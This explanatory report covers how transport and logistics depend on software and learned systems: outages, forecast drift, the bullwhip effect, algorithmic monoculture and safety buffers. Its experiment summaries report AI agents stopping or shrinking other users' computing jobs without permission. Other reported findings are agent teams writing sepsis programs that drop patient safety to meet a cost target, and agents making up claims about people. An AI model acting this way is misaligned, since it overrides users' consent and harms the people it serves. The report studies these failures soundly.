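Two of the suppliers sold products that use machine learning. CrowdStrike's security software uses it to recognise attacks, but conventional code caused the crash. The update used rules with 21 inputs, while the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Blue Yonder sells demand forecasts based on machine learning, but its customers reported problems with warehouses and pay. Accounts of the other three failures do not mention AI.

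AI therefore made little visible difference. Losing a forecast might have been easier to handle than losing ordinary records. A grocer can manage without a forecast by repeating last week's order and accepting some waste, but without stock records it doesn't know what is in the warehouse.

AI may matter more indirectly, because it helps people find security flaws faster. Suppliers then have to issue more patches, often in a hurry, and any of them could be faulty. This became a popular explanation for a run of American outages in November 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) links them to the faster discovery of flaws, and Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software.

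There is little evidence for that explanation so far. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) lists nine incidents in six days, including the nationwide ground stop, but found explicit reports of patching work in only one, at the National Security Agency. None of the reports described an attack. Officials had no evidence that the outages were connected, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

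AI also adds suppliers. A freight company that uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails depends on its own computers, the agent's developer, the company that runs the language model and the cloud service that hosts it. If each of the four works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the agent works about 98% of the time, so it is unavailable for about a week a year. Anthropic, which provides language models, was among the companies with incidents on Hochstein's list. If many freight companies use the same model, they may also make the same mistakes while it is running.

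### How concentrated are the suppliers?

The best available figures for logistics software are for Blue Yonder, which supplies 46 of the top 100 manufacturers, 64 of the top 100 consumer goods companies and 76 of the top 100 retailers, according to the security news site GBHackers.

These figures are high, but they count customers without measuring how much each one depends on Blue Yonder. A retailer might use the software to plan next season's stock or to move today's lettuce, and an outage would cause trouble within days only in the second case. The 2024 attack affected services that Blue Yonder hosted, so customers that ran its software on their own servers were at less risk.

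Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations, which had installed the software on computers they needed to run flights, banks and hospitals. A supplier's share of the world's computers can therefore understate how much an airline depends on it.

The market research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure. That share may understate how many businesses rely on them, because a business may use software from a small company that rents its servers from one of the three. It is harder to tell how many logistics companies' AI agents rely on the same language models, because customers see the agent's name but not necessarily the model it runs on.

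### Are large suppliers safer?

A large supplier can afford specialists on every shift, duplicate data centres and more thorough testing. It can also find a fault at one customer and fix it before it affects the others. A port with three IT employees can't match this. NotPetya supports the argument for large suppliers, since it reached one of the world's largest shipping companies through a tax program from a small Ukrainian firm.

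Large suppliers still fail, usually for reasons other than attacks. Software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused most of the major cloud outages of 2026, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The outage tracker Downdetector logged 6.4 million American reports in one week that November, but its research chief thought this was partly a coincidence and saw a falling trend, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Such reports can't show whether large suppliers are more reliable than small ones, because people file more complaints about a popular service than an obscure one for the same fault. A fair comparison would need the hours lost per customer at large and small suppliers doing similar work.

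Sharing a large supplier can increase the total harm, even if large suppliers are more reliable. Suppose ten equal ports each run their own software and lose three days a year, for a total of 30 port-days. If they all switch to one large supplier and each loses only one day a year, the total falls to 10 port-days, but all ten ports close on the same day.

If each port has 10% spare capacity, the nine that stay open can handle 90% of a closed port's cargo. With separate systems, only 10% of the cargo from those 30 port-days is stuck, or three port-days' worth. With a shared system, all the ports close at once, so all 10 port-days of cargo are stuck. More than three times as much cargo is delayed, even though the shared software is three times as reliable. This calculation leaves out the cost of diverting ships and the rare days when two separate systems fail together.

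For payroll, the large supplier would be better, because one coffee shop's working computer doesn't help another shop pay its staff. The case for keeping separate suppliers is strongest where customers can switch to a competitor at short notice and the competitor has room for them.

On Friday 4 December 2026, South Africa's state-owned port operator, Transnet, found malicious software and isolated one of its terminal operating systems. This affected all five of its container terminals, according to Reuters' *South Africa's Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026). On Sunday the company declared force majeure, a formal notice that events outside its control were preventing it from meeting its contracts. Durban Gateway Terminal, which is independently operated and runs its own systems, was unaffected. Its ability to help would depend on its spare berths, cranes and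 storage space.

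## What can go wrong with learned systems that does not go wrong with ordinary software?

A learned system can keep running while it gives wrong answers that look reasonable, and people may act on them for weeks. Ordinary software can do this too, but a programmer can usually find the faulty rule and correct it, while a trained model may contain no such rule.

The table lists five failures that are likely to matter more as learned systems spread. None is unique to learned systems, since optimisers and even simple formulas can cause some of the same problems. The evidence for two of the five comes only from experiments.

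| Failure | Evidence from operation | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change after training | Grocery deliveries in 2020 | Simulated typhoon warnings |
| Predictions change behaviour | Navigation apps | Simulated cities and supply chains |
| Many users share the same errors | No clear transport case | Simulated freight market, tests of language models |
| Agents for separate users get in each other's way | No clear transport case | Simulated budgets, calendars and bookings |
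| The measured target leaves something out | Road tests of ORION, an optimiser | Simulated software teams |

### An error that looks like bad luck

Britain's flight planning system set off an alarm and stopped within seconds of receiving a flight plan it couldn't handle. A learned system's errors can be harder to notice. Suppose a warehouse's forecasting model starts predicting five lamps a day too few. The warehouse sells 100 a day on average, and between 80 and 120 on about two days in three. A manager who sees a forecast of 95 and sales of 104 has no reason to suspect the model.

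The error shows up only in the average. Over *n* days, chance typically moves the average by about 20/√*n* lamps. After 64 days that is 2.5 lamps, half the steady error of five, but by then the warehouse has ordered 320 lamps too few. A forecast that was 50 lamps too low would stand out on the first day. Moderate errors can do more damage than large ones because they go unnoticed for longer.

Even this assumes that somebody compares the forecasts with sales, and automation complacency makes that less likely the longer a model has been right.

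### When the past stops being a guide

A model learns from past data, so it works best while the future resembles the past. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. When shoppers began stockpiling in 2020, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. In an order of 20 items, about eight predictions would be wrong instead of one or two. The company had to retrain the model.

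In late 2023, attacks in the Red Sea led many container ships to sail around Africa instead. The detour adds roughly 3,500 nautical miles between Asia and northern Europe, or about nine days at 16 knots. A conventional program that divides distance by speed gives a sensible arrival date as soon as somebody enters the new distance. A model that has learned from past voyages that the trip takes a month will keep predicting a month, unless its designers included the route among its inputs. Planners could correct for the Red Sea diversions because shipping lines announced them, but they are less likely to be able to correct for an unannounced change or for false satellite positions in the model's data.

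Retraining helps, but it takes time to work. Suppose a model averages the last eight weeks of sales, and demand jumps from 100 to 200 a week. Four weeks later it still predicts 150. Averaging two weeks would let it catch up sooner, but random variation would move the forecast twice as much. When demand falls back, the same delay leaves the warehouse with too much stock.

The best protection is probably to run a simple forecast, such as last week's sales, alongside the model. If the simple forecast does better for several days, staff know something has changed and can use that forecast while they retrain the model.

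### One extra case of beer

Unlike a sales forecast, a language model can read a warning that a port may close. Researchers have used the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, to test whether the model then orders stock sensibly.

The game has four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and the other players decide how many to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to each other, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players pay for holding stock and for orders they can't fill on time, and they try to keep the total cost low.

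Suppose customers have been buying four cases a week and start buying five. Each player wants to hold two weeks' demand in stock. The retailer orders seven cases, five to replace what it sold and two to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees orders rise from four to seven, so it orders 13, seven to replace what it shipped and six to raise its stock. By the same rule, the distributor orders 13 plus 18, or 31, and the factory brews 31 plus 54, or 85, which is 81 more than it brewed before customers started buying one extra case.

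This growth in swings along the chain is called the bullwhip effect. Real players may not overreact so neatly, but they often make the swings worse by forgetting about orders already on their way.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students. The best setup, which included a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, had costs up to 80% lower than those of the student teams.

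But the models were unreliable. Across 30 identical games, the standard deviation of the total cost was 26% of the average for Qwen-3 4B (a small open model), 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. Orders varied between games even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, and the variation was larger closer to the factory. Asking the model 100 times and using its most common answer didn't fix this. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a sound ordering method, so asking again mostly produced the same mistakes.

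A spending limit prevented panic orders and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Further training helped more. When one shared Qwen model trained on the experience of all four companies, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its cost in the worst game fell from 2,847 to 1,353. Extreme orders remained when each company's model trained only on that company's costs. This is a serious limitation because real suppliers and retailers are separate businesses that may not want to share their costs.

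### A typhoon that may not arrive

The models in that study date from 2025. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested newer models in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, using a version of the game in which a typhoon might close an import port for three days. The first warning put the chance of closure at 50%. Four days later, an update raised it to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

A closure would cut the importer off from about 12 units of stock. One simple rule is to order that amount multiplied by the probability of a closure, which comes to six extra units after the first warning. The table shows the extra orders across the whole chain when the update raised the risk, and how much having warnings changed the average cost over all outcomes.

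| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 14.0 | −0.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +16.0% |

The warnings raised average costs for all four language-model chains, although only the two Claude increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. Even when the port did close, the warnings didn't measurably help any of these chains.

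One reason is that most of the models also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which don't receive goods directly through the port. When the researchers made a simple rule do the same, the downstream companies drained the importer's stock just before the closure.

The experiment covered only ten patterns of customer demand, and the researchers set the models to low reasoning effort, so the same models might do better with more reasoning. There was also little to gain, since even the best simple rule they tried saved only about 1% over 1,000 demand patterns. Still, a business could reasonably use a language model to extract the dates and probability from a warning, then let a formula decide how much to order.

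### Drivers who follow the forecast

A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a navigation app predicts which route out of a concert will be fastest, many drivers take it, and it stops being the fastest.

Suppose 1,000 cars leave the concert. The main road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. A side road takes 12 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars. If the app sends everyone down the empty side road, the trip takes 32 minutes. If it allows for the effect of its own advice, it can send 400 cars that way, and both routes take 20 minutes. Sending only 200 would cut the average trip to 19.2 minutes, but the app would then have to send 800 drivers down the slower road.

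Such diversions happened in 2017, when apps repeatedly sent drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* cites a 2018 University of California, Berkeley study that found new jams could form if just 20% of drivers followed an app's advice during congestion.

Navigation apps may send more traffic to main roads than to side streets. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. As more drivers followed the apps, traffic shifted towards the main roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on high-capacity roads rose from 18% when no one used an app to 36% when everyone did. Across the three cities, drivers used up to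 14% fewer road segments when everyone followed an app.

In a simulation of heavy traffic, navigation apps reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit often shrank as use grew. In Rome, universal use of one service raised simulated emissions by 9%. The simulation used routes based on typical traffic, so it left out the apps' ability to react to jams as they form. The companies also keep their methods secret, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from trained models and how much from ordinary route search.

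*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's six-month test of a remedy in ten American cities. Google alternated between the usual version of Google Maps and one that steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments in each city if another route took about as long. The modified version changed fewer than 2% of trips, but speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%.

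The gains are small, and the researchers work for Google. But they alternated between the two versions, so they had a proper comparison, which the FAA's figures for SMART lack.

### Everyone picks the same carrier

One danger of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, is that they all make a mistake on the same day. Suppose ten warehouses use separate forecasting methods, each badly wrong on 8% of days. If the errors are independent, half or more of the warehouses would be wrong together only about once in five years. If they all switched to a shared model that is badly wrong on 5% of days, each would be wrong less often, but all ten would be wrong together every 20 days on average.

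In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

Their model has two employers hiring from the same pool, but it applies equally well to two shippers choosing carriers. The shippers choose in random order, and each takes the carrier it ranks highest among those still free. If both use the same algorithm's ranking, the second shipper gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas if they rank the carriers separately, the second choice draws on a fresh judgment of which carrier is best.

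Suppose two shippers are choosing among three carriers worth 2, 1 and 0 to each of them. Suppose also that, under one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, a person ranks the best carrier first 57% of the time and an algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each shipper then does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the combined value of their carriers averages 2.47, compared with 2.48 when both rely on people.

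The loss in this example is under half a percent. The theorem proves that such cases exist for any level of human accuracy, but it does not prove that they are common or cause large losses. A sufficiently accurate algorithm will beat independent human judgement.

Systems bought from different AI companies may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

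*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the most relevant test for freight, simulated 50 language-model agents that each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, as many as 38 agents requested the same company, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same one.

The favourite carrier couldn't take every load, so it turned some away and its price rose. The agents then spread their choices across other carriers. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. But prices across the market rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit, and the shippers' average gain halved.

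Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better than waiting for the market to correct itself. It reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gain. Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect. In the simulation, a carrier's reliability did not affect whether it delivered, so the results cover crowding and prices but not quality of service.

Some researchers think the danger of algorithmic monoculture is overstated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the common objections to it fail and the others are not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any measurement of monoculture depends on which models and questions researchers choose,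 and how much agreement they would expect from independent models.

These are good reasons not to treat a figure like 60% as a measure of harm. They are less reassuring about freight, where the simulated agents drove up prices simply by seeking the same carrier.

### Separate agents, shared capacity

Suppose a port terminal offers 30 truck appointments, exactly enough for ten haulage companies that each have three loads to collect. If each company's booking agent reserves five appointments to be safe, the first six companies take all 30. They use 18 and leave 12 empty, while the other four companies collect nothing.

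Experiments with agents have found a wider range of failures than this overuse of shared capacity. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated researchers sharing a computing budget, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, groups sharing an order or booking, and programmers sharing a release deadline. They compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent coordinate for everyone.

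The coordinator generally did better. With the computing budget, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other. Many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run.

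Agents also acted before reading their messages. In the group bookings, one user's special request almost always reached the agent that made the final booking, but in a third to a half of cases the agent hadn't read it before booking. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings without any changes, 46% succeeded. When they had the system block each booking until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

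Identical agents can also waste capacity by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, they completed six on average. Giving each agent a different number, which seems to have helped them spread out, raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about five.

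None of these experiments involved trucks, ships or aircraft. But a port could use similar remedies, such as letting one program allocate all appointments, or making agents confirm that they still need a slot.

### What the target leaves out

A program that optimizes a measured target can sacrifice something nobody measured. The first version of ORION, UPS's routing software, produced short routes that drivers couldn't use, and UPS had to add a penalty for departing from the usual order of stops. Similarly, a planner that minimizes only time will always leave out a half-hour break, because the break makes the route longer. Safety margins also look like waste, because on most days nothing goes wrong.

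Some goals are hard to express as numbers. Kent and colleagues note that air traffic controllers expect tidy headings and standard flows, which are extremely difficult to put into a cost formula. Optimisers therefore often produce flight paths that meet every formal requirement but look erratic to a controller.

Paliskara and colleagues found a similar conflict in their computing experiment. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs without consent usually scored higher, because the score was based on the value of completed work and did not include consent.

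In a more direct test, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked language-model agents to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging 73 at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient.

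Both goals were explicit, but teams gave up more safety than single agents did. Programs written by a team of nine Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and at most about five with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and more likely to treat problems they found as someone else's responsibility.

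Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. The patients were simulated. All nine agents served the same goal, unlike the booking agents in *Worse Together*.

The experiment suggests that a delivery company should not expect a team of agents to protect drivers' rest just because the instructions mention it. Breaks should be a fixed requirement in the routing program, and a named person should check whether drivers actually take them.

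### Can an air traffic tool hallucinate?

Whether SMART, the FAA's planning tool, could hallucinate, as House Democrats feared, depends on what kind of model it contains.

Language models can make things up. Paliskara and colleagues found made-up claims about people in 58% of group-booking runs with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents. That figure is approximate, because Claude Opus 5 also judged the runs and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. Speech recognition programs can also add words that nobody said, which would matter if one transcribed pilots' radio messages.

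A traffic forecasting model produces only numbers, so it can't write a convincing report of a runway closure that never happened. An optimiser can recommend a bad route if its data or limits are wrong. It can't make up a waypoint if it can choose only from a list of real ones, but it can mix up two that share a code, as Britain's conventional flight planning program did with DVL.

If a language model summarised SMART's data or wrote the reasons for its recommendations, a convincing but invented reason could lead a specialist to approve a bad route. Conventional software could check every runway, flight number and waypoint in the text against the official database. This would catch an invented runway but might miss a false claim about a real one.

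### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Experiments have often found that people don't catch more errors when a system explains its recommendations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model calculated its estimate were worse than the others at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

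*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested AI explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. If a tool makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and staff accept 80% of both the right and the wrong ones, they catch four errors. If explanations raise both acceptance rates to 90%, they catch two.

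Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. In difficult mazes, participants were less likely to accept wrong advice if the explanation let them check the route quickly.

The participants in these experiments were not air traffic controllers, who know far more about their task. But the maze result suggests that an explanation might be useful when the user can check it. A traffic manager can check "This sector will have seven aircraft too many at 14:20" against the flight list, but not a score showing that wind contributed 31% to the forecast.

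Checking also takes time. A traffic manager planning two hours ahead may have several minutes to look at the flight list, but a controller with 46 seconds to notice a conflict, as in the earlier example of two aircraft flying towards each other, would have little time to read any explanation.

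## How does society come to depend on these systems, and how serious is it?

Dependence on transport software mostly builds up through decisions that make sense at the time. A company cuts its spare stock, takes on more work than its staff could do by hand, relies on a supplier for technical knowledge, or stops paying for an alternative it never uses. So far this has led to expensive outages that stranded some people, and there is little sign of a permanent loss of control. Most of the evidence concerns conventional software and ordinary business methods, not AI.

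### A better forecast means a smaller buffer

Companies hold safety stock in case demand is higher than expected while they wait for a delivery. A common formula is

safety stock = *z* × forecast error × √lead time.

The lead time is the number of days a delivery takes, the forecast error is the typical error in a day's forecast, and *z* reflects how cautious the company is. Setting *z* to 1.65 gives the company about a 95% chance of not running out before the delivery arrives.

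Suppose a wholesaler sells 100 packs of a medicine a day, deliveries take nine days and the forecast is typically off by 40 packs a day. The wholesaler needs a safety stock of 1.65 × 40 × 3, or 198 packs. If a trained model halves the error, 99 packs give the same protection against a bad forecast. But the formula doesn't account for ransomware or a closed port. If either stops deliveries when only the safety stock is left, the wholesaler runs out after about one day instead of two.

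The smaller buffer can still be the right choice for the wholesaler. If a pack costs $4 a year to store and finance, holding 99 fewer saves $396 a year. If deliveries stop for three days once every ten years and the wholesaler earns $10 on each pack, having 99 fewer to sell costs it $990 per stoppage, or an average of $99 a year.

Wholesalers' accounts don't include the harm that shortages do to patients. Once that harm is counted, the losses from cutting buffer stocks can exceed the savings. If one wholesaler runs out, pharmacies can buy from another, but if all of them have cut their buffers and one failure stops all their deliveries, pharmacies have nowhere else to go. If each missing pack then does $40 of harm to a patient, the total loss is $50 a pack, or $495 a year per wholesaler, which is more than the $396 saved.

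Real companies show a similar trade-off. In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2023) studied about 2,500 American manufacturers between 1971 and 2019, of which roughly 185 adopted just-in-time production, which relies on small, frequent deliveries. Adopters cut their stock relative to sales by 13%, and their sales rose by 9%. But their sales were also 30% to 50% more sensitive to economy-wide order backlogs than those of other firms.

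In Ortiz's model of the whole economy, the leaner version has 8.8% higher profits in normal times than a version based on the 1970s and 1980s, but its output falls more than twice as far in a supply disruption on the scale of early 2020. The company data don't prove that just-in-time caused the gains, since successful firms may be more likely to adopt it. Just-in-time also long predates today's AI, though better forecasts likewise push companies to hold less stock.

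Dependence that comes from holding low stocks is probably the easiest kind to undo, because companies mainly need money and warehouse space to rebuild them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)* describes how American inventories recovered after the 1990s, as manufacturers used them to insure against long and erratic shipping. Dunn and Leibovici (2023), in *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*, found that firms appeared to be moving away from just-in-time and holding more parts and materials. By Ortiz's figures, however, stocks were still about 20% lower relative to sales than in 1970.

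### More work than people could do by hand

A manual fallback can become inadequate as traffic grows, even if staff remain just as skilled at it. Suppose a port moves 1,000 containers a day and its staff could handle 400 with paper worksheets. An outage would then add 600 containers a day to the backlog. If better software lets the port grow to 2,000 a day but staff can still handle only 400 by hand, an outage would add 1,600 a day, nearly three times as many.

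A port that refused to grow beyond what it could handle by hand would lose business to its neighbours. But if a port does grow past that point, its neighbours will find it harder to help when a backlog builds up. If the next port has room for 600 extra containers a day, it could once have taken the whole backlog, but now it can take less than 40% of it.

Britain's air traffic service, NATS, has the same problem. When its automatic system failed in 2023, staff could enter by hand less than a tenth of the flight plans that the system handled on a busy day.

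### The supplier knows more than the owner

On 8 September 2026, NATS had another large failure. Controllers at its London Area Control centre, who mostly handle flights above 24,500 feet over England and Wales, lost access to some live flight data. NATS (2026) traced the problem to a previously unknown defect in old, conventional software. NATS engineers restored the service, but the company's supplier wrote the permanent fix.

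In 2023, too, the manufacturer found the faulty message after NATS's engineers had spent hours looking for it. The review of that failure recommended that NATS involve suppliers much sooner and go over its technical documentation, Computer Weekly reported.

Operators often have good reason to leave knowledge of the code to the supplier. An in-house expert on a program that fails once in five years gets little practice, while the supplier's engineers work on it every day and learn from faults at other customers. But help is slow when many customers need it at once. If a supplier has 10 engineers who understand the code and each customer needs five of them for a day, repairing the systems of 40 customers takes 20 days.

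With machine-learning systems, the supplier may keep even more of the knowledge. A customer that has the source code of a conventional program can hire another company to read and repair it. To replace a trained model, that company would also need suitable data and the means to train and test a new one.

### Paying for people who have nothing to do

The more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is to justify the cost of an alternative. Employing enough staff to enter most flight plans by hand would have cost NATS £10.75 million a year, while the 2023 failure caused a loss of £75 million to £100 million. Even if those staff could have prevented the whole loss, they would be worth the cost only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years.

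If the failure happened once every five years, the average loss would be £15 million to £20 million a year, and the staff would be worth their cost. Better software that cut the rate to once every twenty years would reduce the average loss to £5 million a year or less, and dismissing the staff would then save money even when everyone's losses are counted.

It is hard to know which rate is right. A failure that happens once every five years on average has about a one in seven chance of not happening in a given ten-year period. A manager could easily mistake a lucky decade for evidence that the system had become safer.

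Such staff would probably not have helped much in September 2026 either, because a different system failed. A full manual alternative to every system would cost far more.

Resilience also benefits people who don't pay for it. If one airline agrees to higher charges for a more robust service, its rivals get the same service. After the September failure, the controllers' union Prospect accused Ryanair and other airlines of campaigning to "defund air traffic control" to protect their profits. Prospect has an interest in more investment, but airlines have a reason to resist charges they pay every day for a benefit they rarely notice. But airlines bore most of the losses in 2023, so cutting too far would be expensive for them too.

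### Are failures inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, not because they are frequent. The best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread a small local fault.

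The September failure fits the premise about complexity well. According to *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos* (Harding, 2026), only a very specific combination of events could corrupt the data, and the defect left an opening of only about one millisecond.

Such coincidences become more common as traffic grows. Suppose a fault occurs only when one kind of event follows another within a millisecond, and each kind happens at random 100 times a day. They will coincide about once every 24 years. If traffic doubles and each happens 200 times a day, they will coincide about once every six years. Testers are unlikely to find the combination by chance at either rate.

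The premise about tight coupling fits this failure less well. An automatic safeguard cut the link between the faulty system and the London centre to stop the error from spreading. Controllers still had radar and radio, and they manually arranged the transfers between control centres that software normally handles. NATS kept the work manageable by reducing the number of aircraft in the air, which it could do because planes could wait at the gate.

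They couldn't wait indefinitely, because more aircraft were landing than leaving. An airport with 20 free parking stands fills up in an hour if 30 aircraft land and ten leave. As British airports became congested, some inbound flights had to divert. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, about 1,800 fewer than it had forecast, and reported that every aircraft stayed safe.

Ports and warehouses are generally less tightly coupled than air traffic, since a container of lamps can wait for days. But every cut in safety stock shortens the delay a supply chain can absorb, so the chain can move towards the kind of system Perrow warned about without becoming more complex.

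The theory is also hard to disprove. It sets no time limit, so a long run without accidents doesn't contradict it. And people often discover how complex a system was only after it fails.

### Air traffic control as the counterexample

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) were among the researchers who answered Perrow by pointing to organisations that run complex, fast-moving operations and very rarely have a serious accident. Air traffic control and aircraft carriers were two of their main examples. They attributed the low accident rate to expert staff, stable technical processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. In an emergency, authority in these organisations passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

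NATS's controllers fit this description better than its engineering organisation did. In 2023, the controllers kept flights safe, but the repair was slow and nobody was in overall charge of it.

The service does seem to have learned from the 2023 failure. In June 2026 the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, closed the last two recommendations from the 2023 review, including one about keeping as much airspace as possible open during a major disruption. The next failure came three months later. This time NATS briefed airlines and airports 15 minutes after its chief executive alerted the government, whereas in 2023 airlines and airports had waited hours for the first such call. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost at £33 million (Muncaster, 2026, *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*), less than half the estimate for 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2023 failure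 fell on a holiday weekend and the two estimates may count different losses.

Learning from one failure did not prevent another in a different system, which is what Perrow would expect, but it probably made the second one easier to manage. So far, Perrow's theory fits the evidence on outages better, while the high-reliability account better fits the evidence on the safety of aircraft in flight.

That safety record is limited evidence because the researchers chose organisations that had done well, so their examples reveal little about how many similar ones had not. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* found a gap between the theory and practice in air traffic control. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, although no outage or AI system is known to have contributed.

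The controllers' federation IFATCA (2025) argues that air traffic services might be less reliable without people who can adapt to changing situations. IFATCA represents controllers and so has an interest in this argument, but both British failures support it. Learned systems could make some of the other conditions harder to meet. For example, if a supplier retrains a model every month, the model's behaviour may change each time, and staff have less time to learn when not to trust it.

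### Could society forget how to run things?

Dan Hendrycks and other researchers on AI risk have warned of enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities as AI does more for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out the argument that each decision to hand over a task is reasonable by itself, but that together these decisions leave people without the skills and judgement to manage on their own. Past some threshold the process reinforces itself, because less capable people have more reason to delegate.

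*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear that people will lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The paper itself argues that the deeper loss would be in people's ability to work out what matters to them and commit to it. Evidence about ports and flight plans can hardly test this claim.

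In transport, companies do delegate work to these systems for good reasons, and unused skills can fade. The argument's next step, that society becomes helpless, is much weaker. Hardly anyone could ever plan a container yard, and most people lose nothing when a yard planner forgets how. Society needs only enough people who can do the job or teach it.

People can also regain a skill. Shipping companies are retraining captains in traditional navigation because of jamming of satellite navigation. A gradual loss with no such warning is more worrying. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) therefore calls for agreed measures of human abilities, such as numeracy and working memory, so that somebody would notice a widespread decline. For transport, it would be more useful to count the people who can still use each backup method.

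### Would institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy and the state without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. If AI replaces much of that, they have less reason to respond to people, and those that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors.

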